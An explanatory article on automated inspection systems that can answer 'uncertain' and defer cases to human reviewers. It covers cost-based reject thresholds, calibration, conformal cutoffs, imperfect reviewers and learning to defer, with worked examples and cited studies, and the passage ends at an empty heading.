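# Automated inspection that can answer "uncertain": how sending cases to human reviewers trades missed defects against workload

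## How a monitoring system with an "uncertain" output works

Automated inspection uses software and sensors, such as cameras or X-ray scanners, to look for problems like a scratch on a part, a knife in a bag, a miner without a helmet or a tumour on a mammogram. The simplest systems answer either "defect" or "no defect", and they can fail in two ways. A miss is a real defect that the whole system lets pass. A false alarm is a sound case that the system marks or rejects as defective. Many systems can also answer "uncertain", which leaves the case to a person. This is called deferral, and the person is called the reviewer, whether they are a line inspector, a security screener or a radiologist.

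The software is meant to decide the easy cases, which are the majority, and leave the rest to human reviewers. The share of all cases sent to reviewers is the review rate, and the share the software decides by itself is the coverage. A count of missed defects means little without the review rate, because a system that sends every case to a reviewer makes no mistakes itself but saves no work.

### From sensor to record

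*MonitorVLM-v2* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that watches ten camera feeds in an underground mine for breaches of 35 safety rules. A small detector checks one frame per second and discards frames with no people in them. When someone appears, the system passes three frames from a three-second window to a vision-language model, which handles images and text together. The model gives a probability to each of 36 possible answers, one per rule plus "no violation", rather than describing the scene. The software then measures how spread out the probabilities are. If almost all the probability is on one answer, an operator sees that answer and confirms or corrects it. If the probabilities are more spread out, the operator sees the three most likely answers. The system records an answer only after a person has confirmed it.

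The operator's decision can also serve as a training label. Before the full deployment, inspectors at the mine corrected the labels on uncertain and failed cases and added 500 of these cases to the training set in each of four rounds. Accuracy, which here means naming exactly the right rule, rose from 69.84% to 77.21%, while a model without the new labels stayed near 69.9%. The deployed system still stores confirmed violations and corrected false positives for later rounds. A violation that the software misses produces no such label, so this feedback helps least with missed violations, the errors that matter most.

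The order of the steps also affects which cases can reach a reviewer. *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira and colleagues, 2026) describes an inspection line for the print on electric shavers. Software cuts the shaver out of the image, and an anomaly detector scores how far it differs from good units. Shavers with low scores pass as defect-free. The rest go to a classifier that names the defect and estimates its own uncertainty, and ambiguous cases then go to a person. A faulty shaver with a low anomaly score therefore passes without an uncertainty estimate or human review. The team has tested components on stored images but has not yet evaluated the whole line.

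### Who decides

"Human review" can mean three quite different arrangements, and results from one say little about another.

In one design, software decides the clear cases alone and sends the rest to a human reviewer. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) describes this as a double threshold. The classifier gives each case a probability p of being defective. The system might pass cases with p below 0.05, reject those at 0.90 or above, and defer the rest. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) studied the same rule on mammograms under the name "decision referral". The study simulated the rule on stored examinations, using the software's verdict where its confidence was high and the radiologist's original verdict everywhere else.

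In another arrangement, the software ranks or marks cases and a person confirms every one. The mine system works this way. Its uncertainty signal causes the operator to see three candidates instead of one. Because the operator still confirms every case, the system can reduce the workload only by making decisions quicker.

In another design, a person decides first and the software flags decisions that may be wrong. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied such a system in Germany in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The radiologist reads the mammogram first. If the radiologist finds nothing suspicious but the software rates the images highly suspicious, an alert appears with the region marked, and the radiologist can accept or dismiss it. The software also tags many examinations "normal" in the worklist, but radiologists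 still read them. Eisemann and colleagues let the tag close a case only in a hypothetical calculation.

*Using Ensemble Classifiers to Detect Incipient Anomalies* (Jin, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes a mixed design in which a person checks every machine "positive" as well as the most uncertain "negatives". If the person checked only the positives, they would catch false alarms but never see a missed anomaly.

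### Where the uncertainty signal comes from

A classifier usually outputs a probability for each class, and these sum to 1. The simplest measure of its confidence is the highest of these probabilities. The surface-defect system in *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) sends an image to human review when the highest probability is below 0.90, a cut-off its developers chose by trial while building the prototype.

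Entropy takes the whole list into account:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ)

Entropy is zero when one class holds all the probability and largest when every class holds the same amount. With two classes and natural logarithms, a 99-to-1 split gives 0.056 and an even split gives 0.693. For two classes, entropy ranks cases by certainty exactly as the highest probability does, but with more classes the rankings can differ. A case with 0.6 on one class and 0.4 on another has an entropy of 0.67. If that 0.4 is spread evenly over ten classes, the entropy rises to 1.59 while the highest probability stays at 0.6. The mine system sets its threshold at 0.001, which is very strict. If the leftover probability is all on a single rival answer, the top answer needs a probability of about 0.9999 to count as certain.

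Another approach uses an ensemble, a set of models trained separately on the same task, and measures their disagreement by the variance of their outputs. Jin and colleagues point out that this can miss uncertain cases. If every model outputs 0.5, the variance is zero even though the case is highly uncertain. In their tests on chiller faults and eye disease, the distance between the ensemble's average and the decision threshold generally caught more misses than the variance did. Substitutes for an ensemble that need less computation can also fail to show disagreement. Sapoutzoglou and colleagues ran one network repeatedly with small random changes to its weights, and the measured disagreement was 0.00 on all 16 test images. Five separately trained networks did disagree on the same task. The team attributes the zeros to the estimation method and the very small test set. A threshold on this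 signal would have sent no cases to human reviewers.

"Uncertain" can also be a class that the model learns. Butt, Romanelli and de Guzman (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty-Aware Defect Detection for Quality Control in Medical Device Manufacturing*, add an output for "uncertain" and change the training reward. The new reward counts probability placed on the right class k times, probability placed on "uncertain" once, and probability placed on a wrong class not at all. They prove that with C classes, k is useful only between 1 and C, because the best strategy is always to abstain when k is below 1 and never to abstain when k is above C. For a defect/no-defect decision, k therefore has to lie between 1 and 2.

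Some signals measure how unfamiliar the input is. The shaver line's anomaly detector contains a small "student" network that was trained only on good shavers to reproduce the internal features of a "teacher" network. The student makes errors on regions unlike its training data, and the size of the error is the score. This method needs no examples of defects, so it suits factories that produce few defects.

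Finally, a language model can state its confidence in words or as a percentage, but the evidence for relying on this is poor. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, gave two small models multiple-choice questions about food photographs, some of them blurred, compressed or darkened. One model's stated confidence averaged between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. Ferdous compared this stated confidence with the average probability the model had assigned to the pieces of text in its answer. Each measure was scored by the chance that it rates a correct answer above a wrong one, where 0.5 is a coin toss. On heavily downsampled photographs, stated confidence scored 0.50 and the internal probability 0.95. These figures are imprecise because they rest on about eight wrong answers in a hundred, but the gap also appeared under blur and glare.

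In the worst low light, accuracy fell from 99% to 22% but both kinds of confidence barely changed, so neither was a reliable signal of error. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before running the model. Larger models may do better, but the study did not test any. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) found a related fault in the vision-language models they examined, whose stated confidence hardly depends on the reasoning that precedes it. A model can write that it should recheck, reach a wrong answer and still report high confidence. Training meant to improve the reported confidence can weaken its link to the reasoning even further.

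### Calibration

A threshold on a classifier's defect probability makes sense only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that a fraction p of the cases it assigns probability p turn out to be defective. Under a double threshold, the expected number of missed defects is then the sum of p over all the cases that the software passes. For example, if a thousand parts pass at p = 0.01, about ten should be defective. If the true defect rate at that score is 3%, about thirty are defective, and nobody can detect the discrepancy from the scores alone.

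Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared older and newer image classifiers and found that, despite neural networks' reputation for overconfidence, the newer ones were underconfident on images like those in their training. In an inspection system, underconfidence would tend to send people cases the software could have settled. Simply rescaling the outputs corrected much of the problem. For one recent network, it reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.094 to 0.016. On badly corrupted images, though, rescaling could widen the gap, and for another network it did so by 0.034. The study used everyday photographs rather than inspection images, but a factory that changes its lighting after recalibrating still has reason to check again.

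Good calibration alone is also not enough. A model that is right 90% of the time and reports 0.9 confidence for every case is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing which cases to defer.

### Ambiguous images and unfamiliar ones

Low confidence has at least two causes, one of which is that some images are ambiguous. *Morphology-Aware Ambiguity Learning for Wafer Defect Decision Support* (Chu and Chung, 2026) uses maps of failed chips on silicon wafers, where a cluster in the middle may fit the classes "Center" and "Donut" equally well. More training data will not resolve this ambiguity, because the classes overlap. The system gives one label to clear wafers and two candidate labels to those whose two most likely classes are known to look alike, and it sends the rest for full review.

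Other images are unfamiliar, such as those showing a new kind of defect or taken with a new camera. More data does help here, and every class on a shortlist of known classes could be wrong. Researchers call this kind of uncertainty epistemic, and the kind that comes from ambiguous images aleatoric. Entropy alone can't tell them apart, as *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out, since a high value may come from an ambiguous but familiar scene.

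An ensemble can help separate uncertainty due to an ambiguous part from uncertainty due to models that have learned little about such parts. The models' disagreement is the entropy of their averaged prediction minus the average of their individual entropies. If two models both give a part a 50% chance of being defective, the total entropy is 0.693 and the average individual entropy is also 0.693, so there is no disagreement and the part looks ambiguous. If one model gives 99% and the other 1%, the averaged prediction is still 50% and the total entropy is still 0.693, but the average individual entropy is only 0.056. The remaining 0.637 is disagreement, which suggests that neither model has learned much about parts like this one.

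In *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, Inoshita and Ueno (2026) applied this split to photographs of faces. Their method treated images with high disagreement between members as unfamiliar and rejected them or sent them to human review. It kept the label on images with high entropy within members and added a note of the ambiguity. At the same rate of rejecting unfamiliar images, it kept about 1.8 times as many ambiguous familiar faces as a single score did.

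However, the two measures are only roughly separate. The entropy within individual members had a correlation of 0.66 with disagreement among human annotators, as expected, but the "unfamiliarity" measure, which is meant to be separate, also had a correlation of 0.59 with that disagreement. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, cites an image-classifier ensemble in which the two measures were almost perfectly correlated. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (Christensen, Dahl and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 combinations of methods on medical scans. Ensembles did best, but some entanglement remained.

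The names that papers give to types of uncertainty need the same caution. Butt and colleagues call their uncertainty epistemic, yet in their own toy example the model abstains near the boundaries between classes, where ambiguous cases fall. The model could still give a confident wrong answer for a strange part far from any boundary.

### Ten thousand parts

In a made-up example, a factory inspects 10,000 parts, of which 100 are defective. The prevalence (the share of cases that are truly defective) is therefore 1%. A classifier that must answer yes or no misses 20 of the defective parts and wrongly rejects 90 sound ones.

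With an "uncertain" output, the same system defers 500 parts to a human reviewer, a review rate of 5%. These include 16 of the 20 defects it would have missed and 60 of the 90 parts it would have wrongly rejected. If the reviewer makes no mistakes (a large assumption, since real reviewers err and tire), 4 missed defects and 30 false alarms remain.

The signal in this example is good. Five hundred parts picked at random would contain, on average, one of the 20 missed defects. A person who checked only the classifier's rejections would review just 170 parts and could remove all 90 false alarms, but all 20 missed defects would still leave the factory.

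Even so, the classifier would have judged 424 of the 500 reviewed parts correctly without help. The reviews result in 16 fewer misses, so each avoided miss takes about 31 reviews. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a few minutes of an inspector's time. It may be far too much work for a cosmetic scratch but well justified for a defect in a heart valve.

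## When theory says a case should go to a reviewer

Whether avoiding one miss is worth 31 reviews depends on what a review and a miss each cost. A factory that can estimate both, along with the cost of a false alarm, can calculate which parts a person should see. The method comes from *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970). It is usually called the "reject option" because the classifier leaves the case undecided. The name can be confusing in factories, where rejecting a part means scrapping it.

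### Chow's rule with unequal costs

Let M be the cost of a miss, F the cost of a false alarm and R the cost of a review. Assume for now that the classifier is calibrated and that the reviewer is always right (a fallible reviewer would add the probability of an error times its cost to the cost of each review). On average, passing a part with defect probability p costs pM, and rejecting it costs (1 − p)F. Sending it to the reviewer costs R whether or not it is defective.

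Review is cheaper than passing when pM is more than R, and cheaper than rejecting when (1 − p)F is more than R. The reviewer should therefore see the parts for which

R/M < p < 1 − R/F

Suppose a miss costs $1,000, a false alarm $20 and a review $2. The limits are then 2/1,000 = 0.002 and 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. At the lower limit, a reviewer finds one defect in every 500 parts on average, and those 500 reviews cost $1,000, the same as one miss. At the upper limit, one part in ten is sound, so it takes ten reviews, costing $20, to prevent one $20 false alarm.

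At these prices, the factory with 10,000 parts loses $21,800 without deferral, from 20 misses and 90 false alarms. With 500 reviews it loses $5,600, of which $4,000 comes from the 4 remaining misses. Up to 2,000 more reviews would be worth paying for if they caught those 4.

The band can also vanish. The lower limit is below the upper one only if R/M + R/F < 1, or equivalently R < MF/(M + F), which is about $19.61 in this example. If checking a part meant taking it apart at a cost of $25, no parts should go to review. The software should then reject parts with p above F/(M + F), about 0.02, and pass the rest. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) gives the same cutoff for approval decisions without a review option.

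If reviews are free, the band runs from 0 to 1. *Beyond Balanced Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark on power-line inspection, points out that a model can then lower its apparent risk by abstaining more. Its cost formula therefore includes a charge for manual review.

When a miss and a false alarm cost the same, the band is symmetrical around 0.5. If a review costs a fifth as much as an error, for example, the band runs from 0.2 to 0.8. Unequal costs shift it. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, a 2026 case study in environmental monitoring, sets the costs of a miss, a false alarm and a review in the ratio 100:3:1. The software then defers a case it would have passed if the chance of error is above 0.01, but a case it would have flagged only if that chance is above 0.333, so the band runs from p = 0.01 to p = 0.667.

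### A lower limit below the prevalence

A lower limit of 0.002 is hard to get below when 1% of parts are defective. A classifier that had learned nothing would give every part p = 0.01, five times the limit, and send every part to the reviewer. To pass a part, the software needs evidence from the image that a defect is about one-fifth as likely as average. A clean image of a sound part may supply that evidence, but a little glare or dust may obscure it.

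Suppose dirt on the lens leaves 3,000 of the 10,000 parts at p = 0.005, so about 15 of them are defective. Chow's rule sends all 3,000 to the reviewer, at a cost of $6,000, to avoid $15,000 in misses. But 199 of every 200 parts the reviewer sees are sound, and an inspector with time for 500 parts can't check 3,000. The formula ignores this limit because it fixes R at $2 per review, however many parts need checking.

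### A fixed number of reviews

When reviewer speed is the bottleneck, it makes more sense to cap the share of cases the software defers, and then pick the cases where a review helps most. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) studies this version of the problem, which Chow had already considered in 1957.

A review by a perfect reviewer saves the expected cost of the software's best guess, which is the smaller of pM and (1 − p)F. If both errors cost 1, the saving is the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is largest at p = 0.5. Muric and Minton therefore recommend reviewing the cases with p nearest 0.5 when the aim is accuracy, however the scores are distributed.

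With M = $1,000 and F = $20, the best cases to review are somewhere else entirely:

| Defect probability p | Cost of passing | Cost of rejecting | Saved by a review, before its $2 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | $1 | $19.98 | $1 |
| 0.002 | $2 | $19.96 | $2 |
| 0.01 | $10 | $19.80 | $10 |
| 0.0196 | $19.61 | $19.61 | $19.61 |
| 0.5 | $500 | $10 | $10 |
| 0.9 | $900 | $2 | $2 |

As p rises, the expected cost of passing a part, pM, climbs steeply, while the expected cost of rejecting it, (1 − p)F, falls slowly. Software without a reviewer would choose the cheaper option, so its expected cost is highest where the two are equal. This happens at p = F/(M + F), about 0.02, which is also where the software would switch from passing to rejecting. Its expected cost is lower at p = 0.5, even though a defect is then as likely as not, because it would reject the part and at worst waste $20.

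Many of the usual uncertainty signals therefore pick the wrong cases for review when costs are this unequal. A defect/no-defect system that defers whenever its highest probability is below 0.90 sends a reviewer every part whose probability of a defect, p, is between 0.1 and 0.9. It passes a part with p = 0.09, at an expected cost of $90, but defers a part with p = 0.85, for which a review saves $3.

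A reviewer with limited time should start with the parts whose review saves the most and work down. If there is only time for parts that save at least $10, the band shrinks to between 0.01 and 0.5. The software then passes the parts between 0.002 and 0.01 and rejects those between 0.5 and 0.9, so both kinds of error increase. The result is the same as applying Chow's rule with a review cost of $10. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved more generally that the best policy is to defer the cases with the highest expected cost, with a cutoff that depends on whether the user sets a price for deferral, a maximum error rate for the decided cases or a minimum coverage.

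Muric and Minton use the review budget to choose a lower cutoff τₗ and an upper cutoff τᵤ. The expected review load H is the number of cases with τₗ ≤ p < τᵤ. The expected number of false alarms is the sum of 1 − p over the cases at or above τᵤ, just as the expected number of misses is a sum of p. Given a budget of B reviews, the method searches for the best-performing pair of cutoffs with H no greater than B. Repeating this for every budget traces the Pareto frontier, the set of pairs that no other pair beats at the same or a lower load.

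Their formal objective is the number of true positives, which ignores false alarms, but the main simulations use the F1 score. F1 is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts the real positives found, FP the false alarms and FN the misses. They drew 10,000 probabilities from each of three distributions, all with one cluster near 0 and another near 1. One distribution is balanced, one has mostly high probabilities and one has mostly low probabilities. For each distribution, they tried 900 pairs of cutoffs, 100 times each.

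On the balanced distribution, the best F1 at a review rate of 20% was about 0.93. Reviewing more cases brought smaller and smaller gains. The share of flagged cases that were real positives rose quickly with the first reviews and then levelled off, while the share of real positives that were found rose more gradually.

The distribution with mostly low scores needed much more review than the one with mostly high scores to reach the same F1. Muric and Minton attribute this to less confident predictions. But the two distributions are essentially mirror images, so their scores are equally far from 0.5. A likelier reason is that F1 gives no credit for correctly passing a negative case.

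The diminishing returns would appear with other distributions too. When both kinds of error are equally serious, the average number of errors prevented by reviewing a case equals the chance that the software is wrong about it. A hundred reviews of cases with an error chance near 50% prevent about 50 errors. Once reviewers reach cases with a 5% chance of error, another hundred reviews prevent about 5. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) traces this pattern to the relation between errors and deferrals in Chow's 1970 paper.

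Muric and Minton also ran the method on scores from their own system for matching database records. The method gave an F1 above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of pairs sent to review. They had no correct answers for the pairs, so they calculated the F1 from the scores, assuming the scores were calibrated.

A factory should be careful about using any of these figures. Even the simulated distribution with mostly low scores has roughly 35% positives, compared with 1% in the factory example. The lowest cutoff in the simulations was 0.01, five times the lower limit calculated from the dollar costs above.

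### Cutoffs chosen from held-out data

Everything so far relies on accurate probabilities. Selective classification, which Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener formalised in 2010, can work without them. It splits the system into a function that gives an answer and a function that decides whether to use it. Its performance is described by coverage, the share of cases the software decides, and selective risk, the error rate among those cases. Stricter cutoffs usually lower both, and a risk-coverage curve plots one against the other.

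Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, choose the confidence cutoff using labelled images not used in training. The user sets a maximum error rate and a small tolerated chance of exceeding it. The algorithm tries a cutoff, counts the errors among the images scoring above it and calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be. It then raises or lowers the cutoff until this upper bound is close to the maximum. The confidence scores only have to rank the images and needn't be true probabilities.

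They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that was right 93.5% of the time. When they set the maximum error rate at 1% and allowed a 0.1% chance of exceeding it, the network answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong.

For inspection, though, the overall error rate is the wrong thing to limit. If 1% of parts are defective, software that passes every part misses every defect but still has an error rate of only 1% and full coverage.

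A factory can instead limit the share of defective parts that the software passes. It collects n defective parts that the classifier has not trained on and sorts their defect scores from low to high. If the limit is α, the cutoff is the k-th lowest score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. The software passes only parts that score below this cutoff. With 199 defective parts and a limit of 5%, the cutoff is the tenth-lowest score.

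If the next defective part is like the other 199, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 200 positions among theirs. Ten of those positions are below the tenth-lowest of the 199 scores, so it has a 5% chance of landing there. If the reviewer makes no mistakes on parts above the cutoff, the system misses at most 5% of defects on average.

This is a form of conformal prediction, a family of methods that use held-out data to limit error rates. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, tried it on two small detectors. With a fixed cutoff of 0.5, one missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and the other missed 8.4%. Meeting a 5% limit required lowering the cutoffs to about 0.28 and 0.42, which brought the average miss rates down to 4.8% and 4.9%.

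The detectors raised false alarms on 2.3% and 1.4% of harmless images at the 5% limit, and on 9.2% and 6.9% at a 1% limit. In a system with deferral, many of these images could go to a reviewer instead. The tighter limit causes more false alarms because some real fires and smoke plumes scored zero, so no cutoff separates them from harmless scenes.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the idea to losses that are not all-or-nothing, such as the share of a defect's area that the software overlooks. They pick the least cautious setting for which

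n/(n + 1) × (average loss on the held-out cases) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

where B is now the largest possible loss on one case. The second term acts like one extra held-out case on which everything goes wrong. In a test on images of gut polyps with a limit of 10%, the software overlooked an average of 9.87% of the polyp area. *Conformal Segmentation in Industrial Surface Defect Detection with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) applies the same method to surface defects.

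The proof requires that the loss never rises as the system becomes more cautious. That is true of the software's own misses, but the whole system's misses could rise if the extra cases tire the reviewer.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many possible sets of held-out data. With 199 defective parts and a 5% limit, the true miss rate of a cutoff varies around 5% with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. A factory that sets its cutoff once could easily have a true miss rate of 6.5%. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method limits the chance that a cutoff exceeds its error limit, and similar methods exist for misses, but these methods need more data.

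For a defect/no-defect decision, Chow's rule and the conformal methods both apply cutoffs to a score. Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova (2026), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance*, compared them on synthetic passport photographs, using 14 rules such as "eyes open" and "no sunglasses". Uncertain cases led to a new photograph instead of a human review. A double threshold, tuned where possible to weight a miss ten times as heavily as a false alarm, wrongly flagged 1.5% of compliant cases and called for a retake in 7.3% of decisions. A conformal method with a separate 10% error limit for violations wrongly flagged 3.9% and called for a retake in 10.4%. It accepted slightly fewer violations, 3.9% against 4.8%, but that gap is within the variation between test runs. On this evidence, the conformal method's advantage is control over the violation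 error rate rather than better results.

### What breaks the guarantees

Miscalibration most harms Chow's rule and Muric and Minton's search, because both rely on p being a true probability. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for each class. A limit as low as 0.002 is also hard to check. To be 95% confident that the defect rate among passed parts is below 0.002, a factory would have to inspect about 1,500 of them and find no defects.

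Conformal cutoffs avoid this problem because they depend only on the order of the scores, but a limit on errors across all cases can still mislead. If a method limits errors to a share α of all cases and the prevalence of defects is π, the error rate among defective cases can be as high as α/π.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, found an example of this in predictions of death within two years for 123 lung-cancer patients. After a correction for prevalence, one model's review rate fell from 100% to 42.5%, and its overall error rate stayed at about 9%, within the 10% limit. But the model cleared, without review, 39% of the patients who went on to die. Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova saw the same problem when a single limit covered both compliant and non-compliant photographs. The method's possible answers included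 the right one for about 90% of photographs overall, but for only 37% of those with posterization, a fault that leaves visible bands of colour. Separate limits for the two classes raised the 37% to 89%.

But separate limits need enough defective examples. With a limit of α and n held-out defective parts, the software can't pass anything when α(n + 1) is less than 1, because no held-out score can serve as the cutoff. A 10% limit needs at least 9 defective parts, a 5% limit 19 and a 1% limit 99. If 1% of parts are defective, finding 99 defective ones means labelling about 9,900 parts. Li and colleagues had about 7 deaths on average in their held-out group of 31 patients. Their separate-limit method cleared only 1.7% of the patients who died, but it did so by sending 95.6% of all patients to review.

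The bare minimum is also a poor basis for a cutoff because the cutoff then depends on a single part, the lowest-scoring defect in the collection. If the collection contains only defects that the existing inspection caught, it leaves out the kind most likely to be missed, and the real miss rate could be well above the limit.

Finally, the guarantee depends on new defective parts resembling the held-out ones. Even when it holds overall, it may not hold for each type of defect. With a 5% limit on misses, Sandireddy's detectors missed more than 8% of the images that showed only smoke, which was offset by fewer misses on the easier images with flames. If the mix of defects shifts towards the harder types, the overall miss rate rises. A new camera, a different product or a change in the weather can also raise it.

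If defects look the same but become three times as common, the conformal limit on the share of defects missed still holds, although the number of misses triples. Chow's rule, however, passes some parts that should go to a reviewer, because the old classifier's scores are now too low. A part it scores at 0.0019 now has a defect probability of about 0.006.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to reweight the held-out cases when the size of the change is known, but a factory with a new product seldom knows it. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes a separate check for inputs that differ from the training data, for example because of a broken sensor or gradual drift. The check can run before the classifier and send such cases to a reviewer, whatever score the classifier would give them. After a change of camera, it might send almost everything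 to reviewers, at least until the factory has collected enough new defects to reset the cutoff.

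## Deferral rules for reviewers who err, tire and fall behind

The limits of 0.002 and 0.9 rest on the assumption that the reviewer never makes a mistake. Suppose instead that the factory's inspector misses 20% of the defective parts they review and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones. A miss still costs $1,000, a false alarm $20 and a review $2.

### The band for an imperfect reviewer

Let m be the share of defective parts that the reviewer passes and f the share of sound parts that the reviewer rejects. Sending a part with defect probability p to review now costs, on average,

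R + pmM + (1 − p)fF

The first term is the cost of the reviewer's time, the second is the cost of defects the reviewer lets through, and the third is the cost of sound parts the reviewer rejects. With the numbers above, the total is 2 + 200p + (1 − p), or 3 + 199p dollars.

Review is cheaper than passing the part when this total is below pM, which gives the lower limit:

p > (R + fF) / ((1 − m)M + fF) = 3/801 ≈ 0.004

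It is cheaper than rejecting the part when the total is below (1 − p)F, which gives the upper limit:

p < ((1 − f)F − R) / ((1 − f)F + mM) = 17/219 ≈ 0.078

If m and f are both zero, these formulas turn back into Chow's R/M and 1 − R/F.

The lower limit hardly changes, but the upper one drops from 0.9 to 0.078 because the reviewer misses one defect in five. If a part has a 50% chance of being defective, rejecting it costs $10 on average, while reviewing it costs $102.50, of which $100 comes from missed defects. The software should therefore reject every part with a defect probability above 0.078 without review, even though about 92% of the parts just above that limit are sound.

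Even a very good reviewer lowers the upper limit considerably. The table keeps wrong rejections at 5% and varies only the reviewer's miss rate.

| Defects the reviewer misses | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0030 | 0.895 |
| 1% | 0.0030 | 0.586 |
| 5% | 0.0032 | 0.246 |
| 10% | 0.0033 | 0.143 |
| 20% | 0.0037 | 0.078 |
| 50% | 0.0060 | 0.033 |

A poor reviewer is still worth using for some parts. At p = F/(M + F), about 0.02, passing and rejecting both cost $19.61, and a review costs 2 + 19.61(m + f) dollars. The review band therefore disappears only when m + f reaches about 0.90.

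Ignoring the upper limit can make the factory miss more defects than it would with no reviewer. In the example with 10,000 parts, the software alone finds 80 defects and misses 20. Sixteen of those 20 are among the 500 parts it sends to review, and the reviewer passes about 3 of them. But the 500 may also include defects that the software would have rejected. If all 80 are among them, the reviewer passes another 16. Adding the 4 defects that never reach review, the factory misses about 23 instead of 20.

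A single miss rate is a simplification, since a part with p = 0.9 may have a crack that no inspector would overlook. But at even odds, review beats rejection only if the reviewer misses fewer than 1.5% of the defects at that score. A factory can measure this miss rate by slipping parts with known defects into the review pile.

Automatic rejection looks attractive here because a false alarm costs only $20, which suits a cheap part that the factory can scrap and remake. That figure doesn't suit a mine camera, where rejecting a case means recording a violation against a worker, or a mammogram, where it means calling a healthy woman back for tests. If a wrong rejection costs $500, the band runs from 0.033 to 0.70. If no machine may reject a case alone, the band has no upper limit, and every case above the lower limit goes to a person.

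The reviewer still misses some defects. Adding a second reviewer who could reject a part alone would cut the cost of reviewing a part with even odds of being defective from $102.50 to about $25. That figure assumes the two reviewers work independently, but their judgments are seldom that independent when they look at the same faint scratch.

### Deferring where the person is better

Reviewers are better at some cases than others; an inspector may spot dents easily but overlook hairline cracks. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced "learning to defer", in which the software takes the reviewer's strengths and weaknesses into account. The paper gives the example of software that is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. If the software went by its uncertainty alone, it would defer these cases, but it should decide them itself if the doctor is even less reliable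 on them. When the doctor knows an illness well, the software should defer more readily than it would based on its uncertainty alone.

The objective adds up the errors of whoever decides each case:

L = average of [(1 − r) × software's loss + r × reviewer's loss]

Here r is 1 if the software defers the case and 0 if it keeps it. Madras and colleagues prove that when the reviewer's loss is the same on every case, this reduces to the older problem behind Chow's rule, in which each deferral carries a fixed penalty. The factory calculation above falls between that special case and the general one, since the reviewer's expected loss depends only on whether the part is defective.

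Mozannar and Sontag (2020) worked out how to train such a system in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. If all errors cost the same and reviews are free, the software should defer whenever the reviewer is at least as likely to be right. It should therefore keep a case it is 60% sure about if the reviewer would be right 55% of the time, but hand over one it is 95% sure about if the reviewer would be right 99% of the time.

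Their network has one output for each class and one for "defer". Each training example raises the output for the correct class, and also raises the "defer" output if the recorded human decision was correct. Let q be the reviewer's chance of being right on a case and η the chance of a given class. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the class output settles at η/(1 + q) and the "defer" output at q/(1 + q). The denominators match, so choosing the largest output means comparing η with q. Training here rewards deferral only on cases the reviewer got right, whereas Butt and colleagues, working on medical devices, train an "uncertain" class whose reward is the same whoever the reviewer is.

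Each training example needs an image, the correct label and a person's decision. The correct label must come from a source other than that person, such as a laboratory test or a customer return. If a factory uses its inspector's verdicts as the labels, the inspector appears to be right every time, and the system learns to defer every case. This is a serious obstacle because inspectors' verdicts are often the only labels a factory has.

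Human decisions on part of the data may be enough to train a deferral rule. In one test on small everyday photographs, Mozannar and Sontag used human answers for 5,000 images to train a model that predicted whether a person would err on 50,000 others. They simulated the reviewer by drawing answers at random from about 50 crowdworkers' labels for each image, which made the reviewer 95.2% accurate. The full system reached 96.3% accuracy, while a simpler method, which trained the software separately and then compared its confidence with the reviewer's, reached 95.1%. The 1.2-point gain came with more than twice the workload, since the full system deferred 48% of the images and the simpler one 21%.

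Madras and colleagues simulated the human reviewer with a second classifier that had extra information. In a test on predicting which criminal defendants would reoffend, they flipped this reviewer's answers on younger defendants 30% of the time. The reviewer was then less accurate overall than the software, but the best combination of the two outperformed either alone because the software deferred less often on younger defendants. A double threshold on the software's score could not have done this, since the score doesn't show whether a case belongs to the group on which the reviewer is unreliable.

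*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to several experts who charge different fees. The system picks the expert with the lowest expected error cost plus fee, and also chooses what extra information to buy for that expert. In a factory, a second camera view would be worth buying if it lowered the inspector's expected error cost by more than its price. The training method needs every expert's answer to every example, which is expensive to collect when the experts are people rather than software.

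### Limited hours for each reviewer

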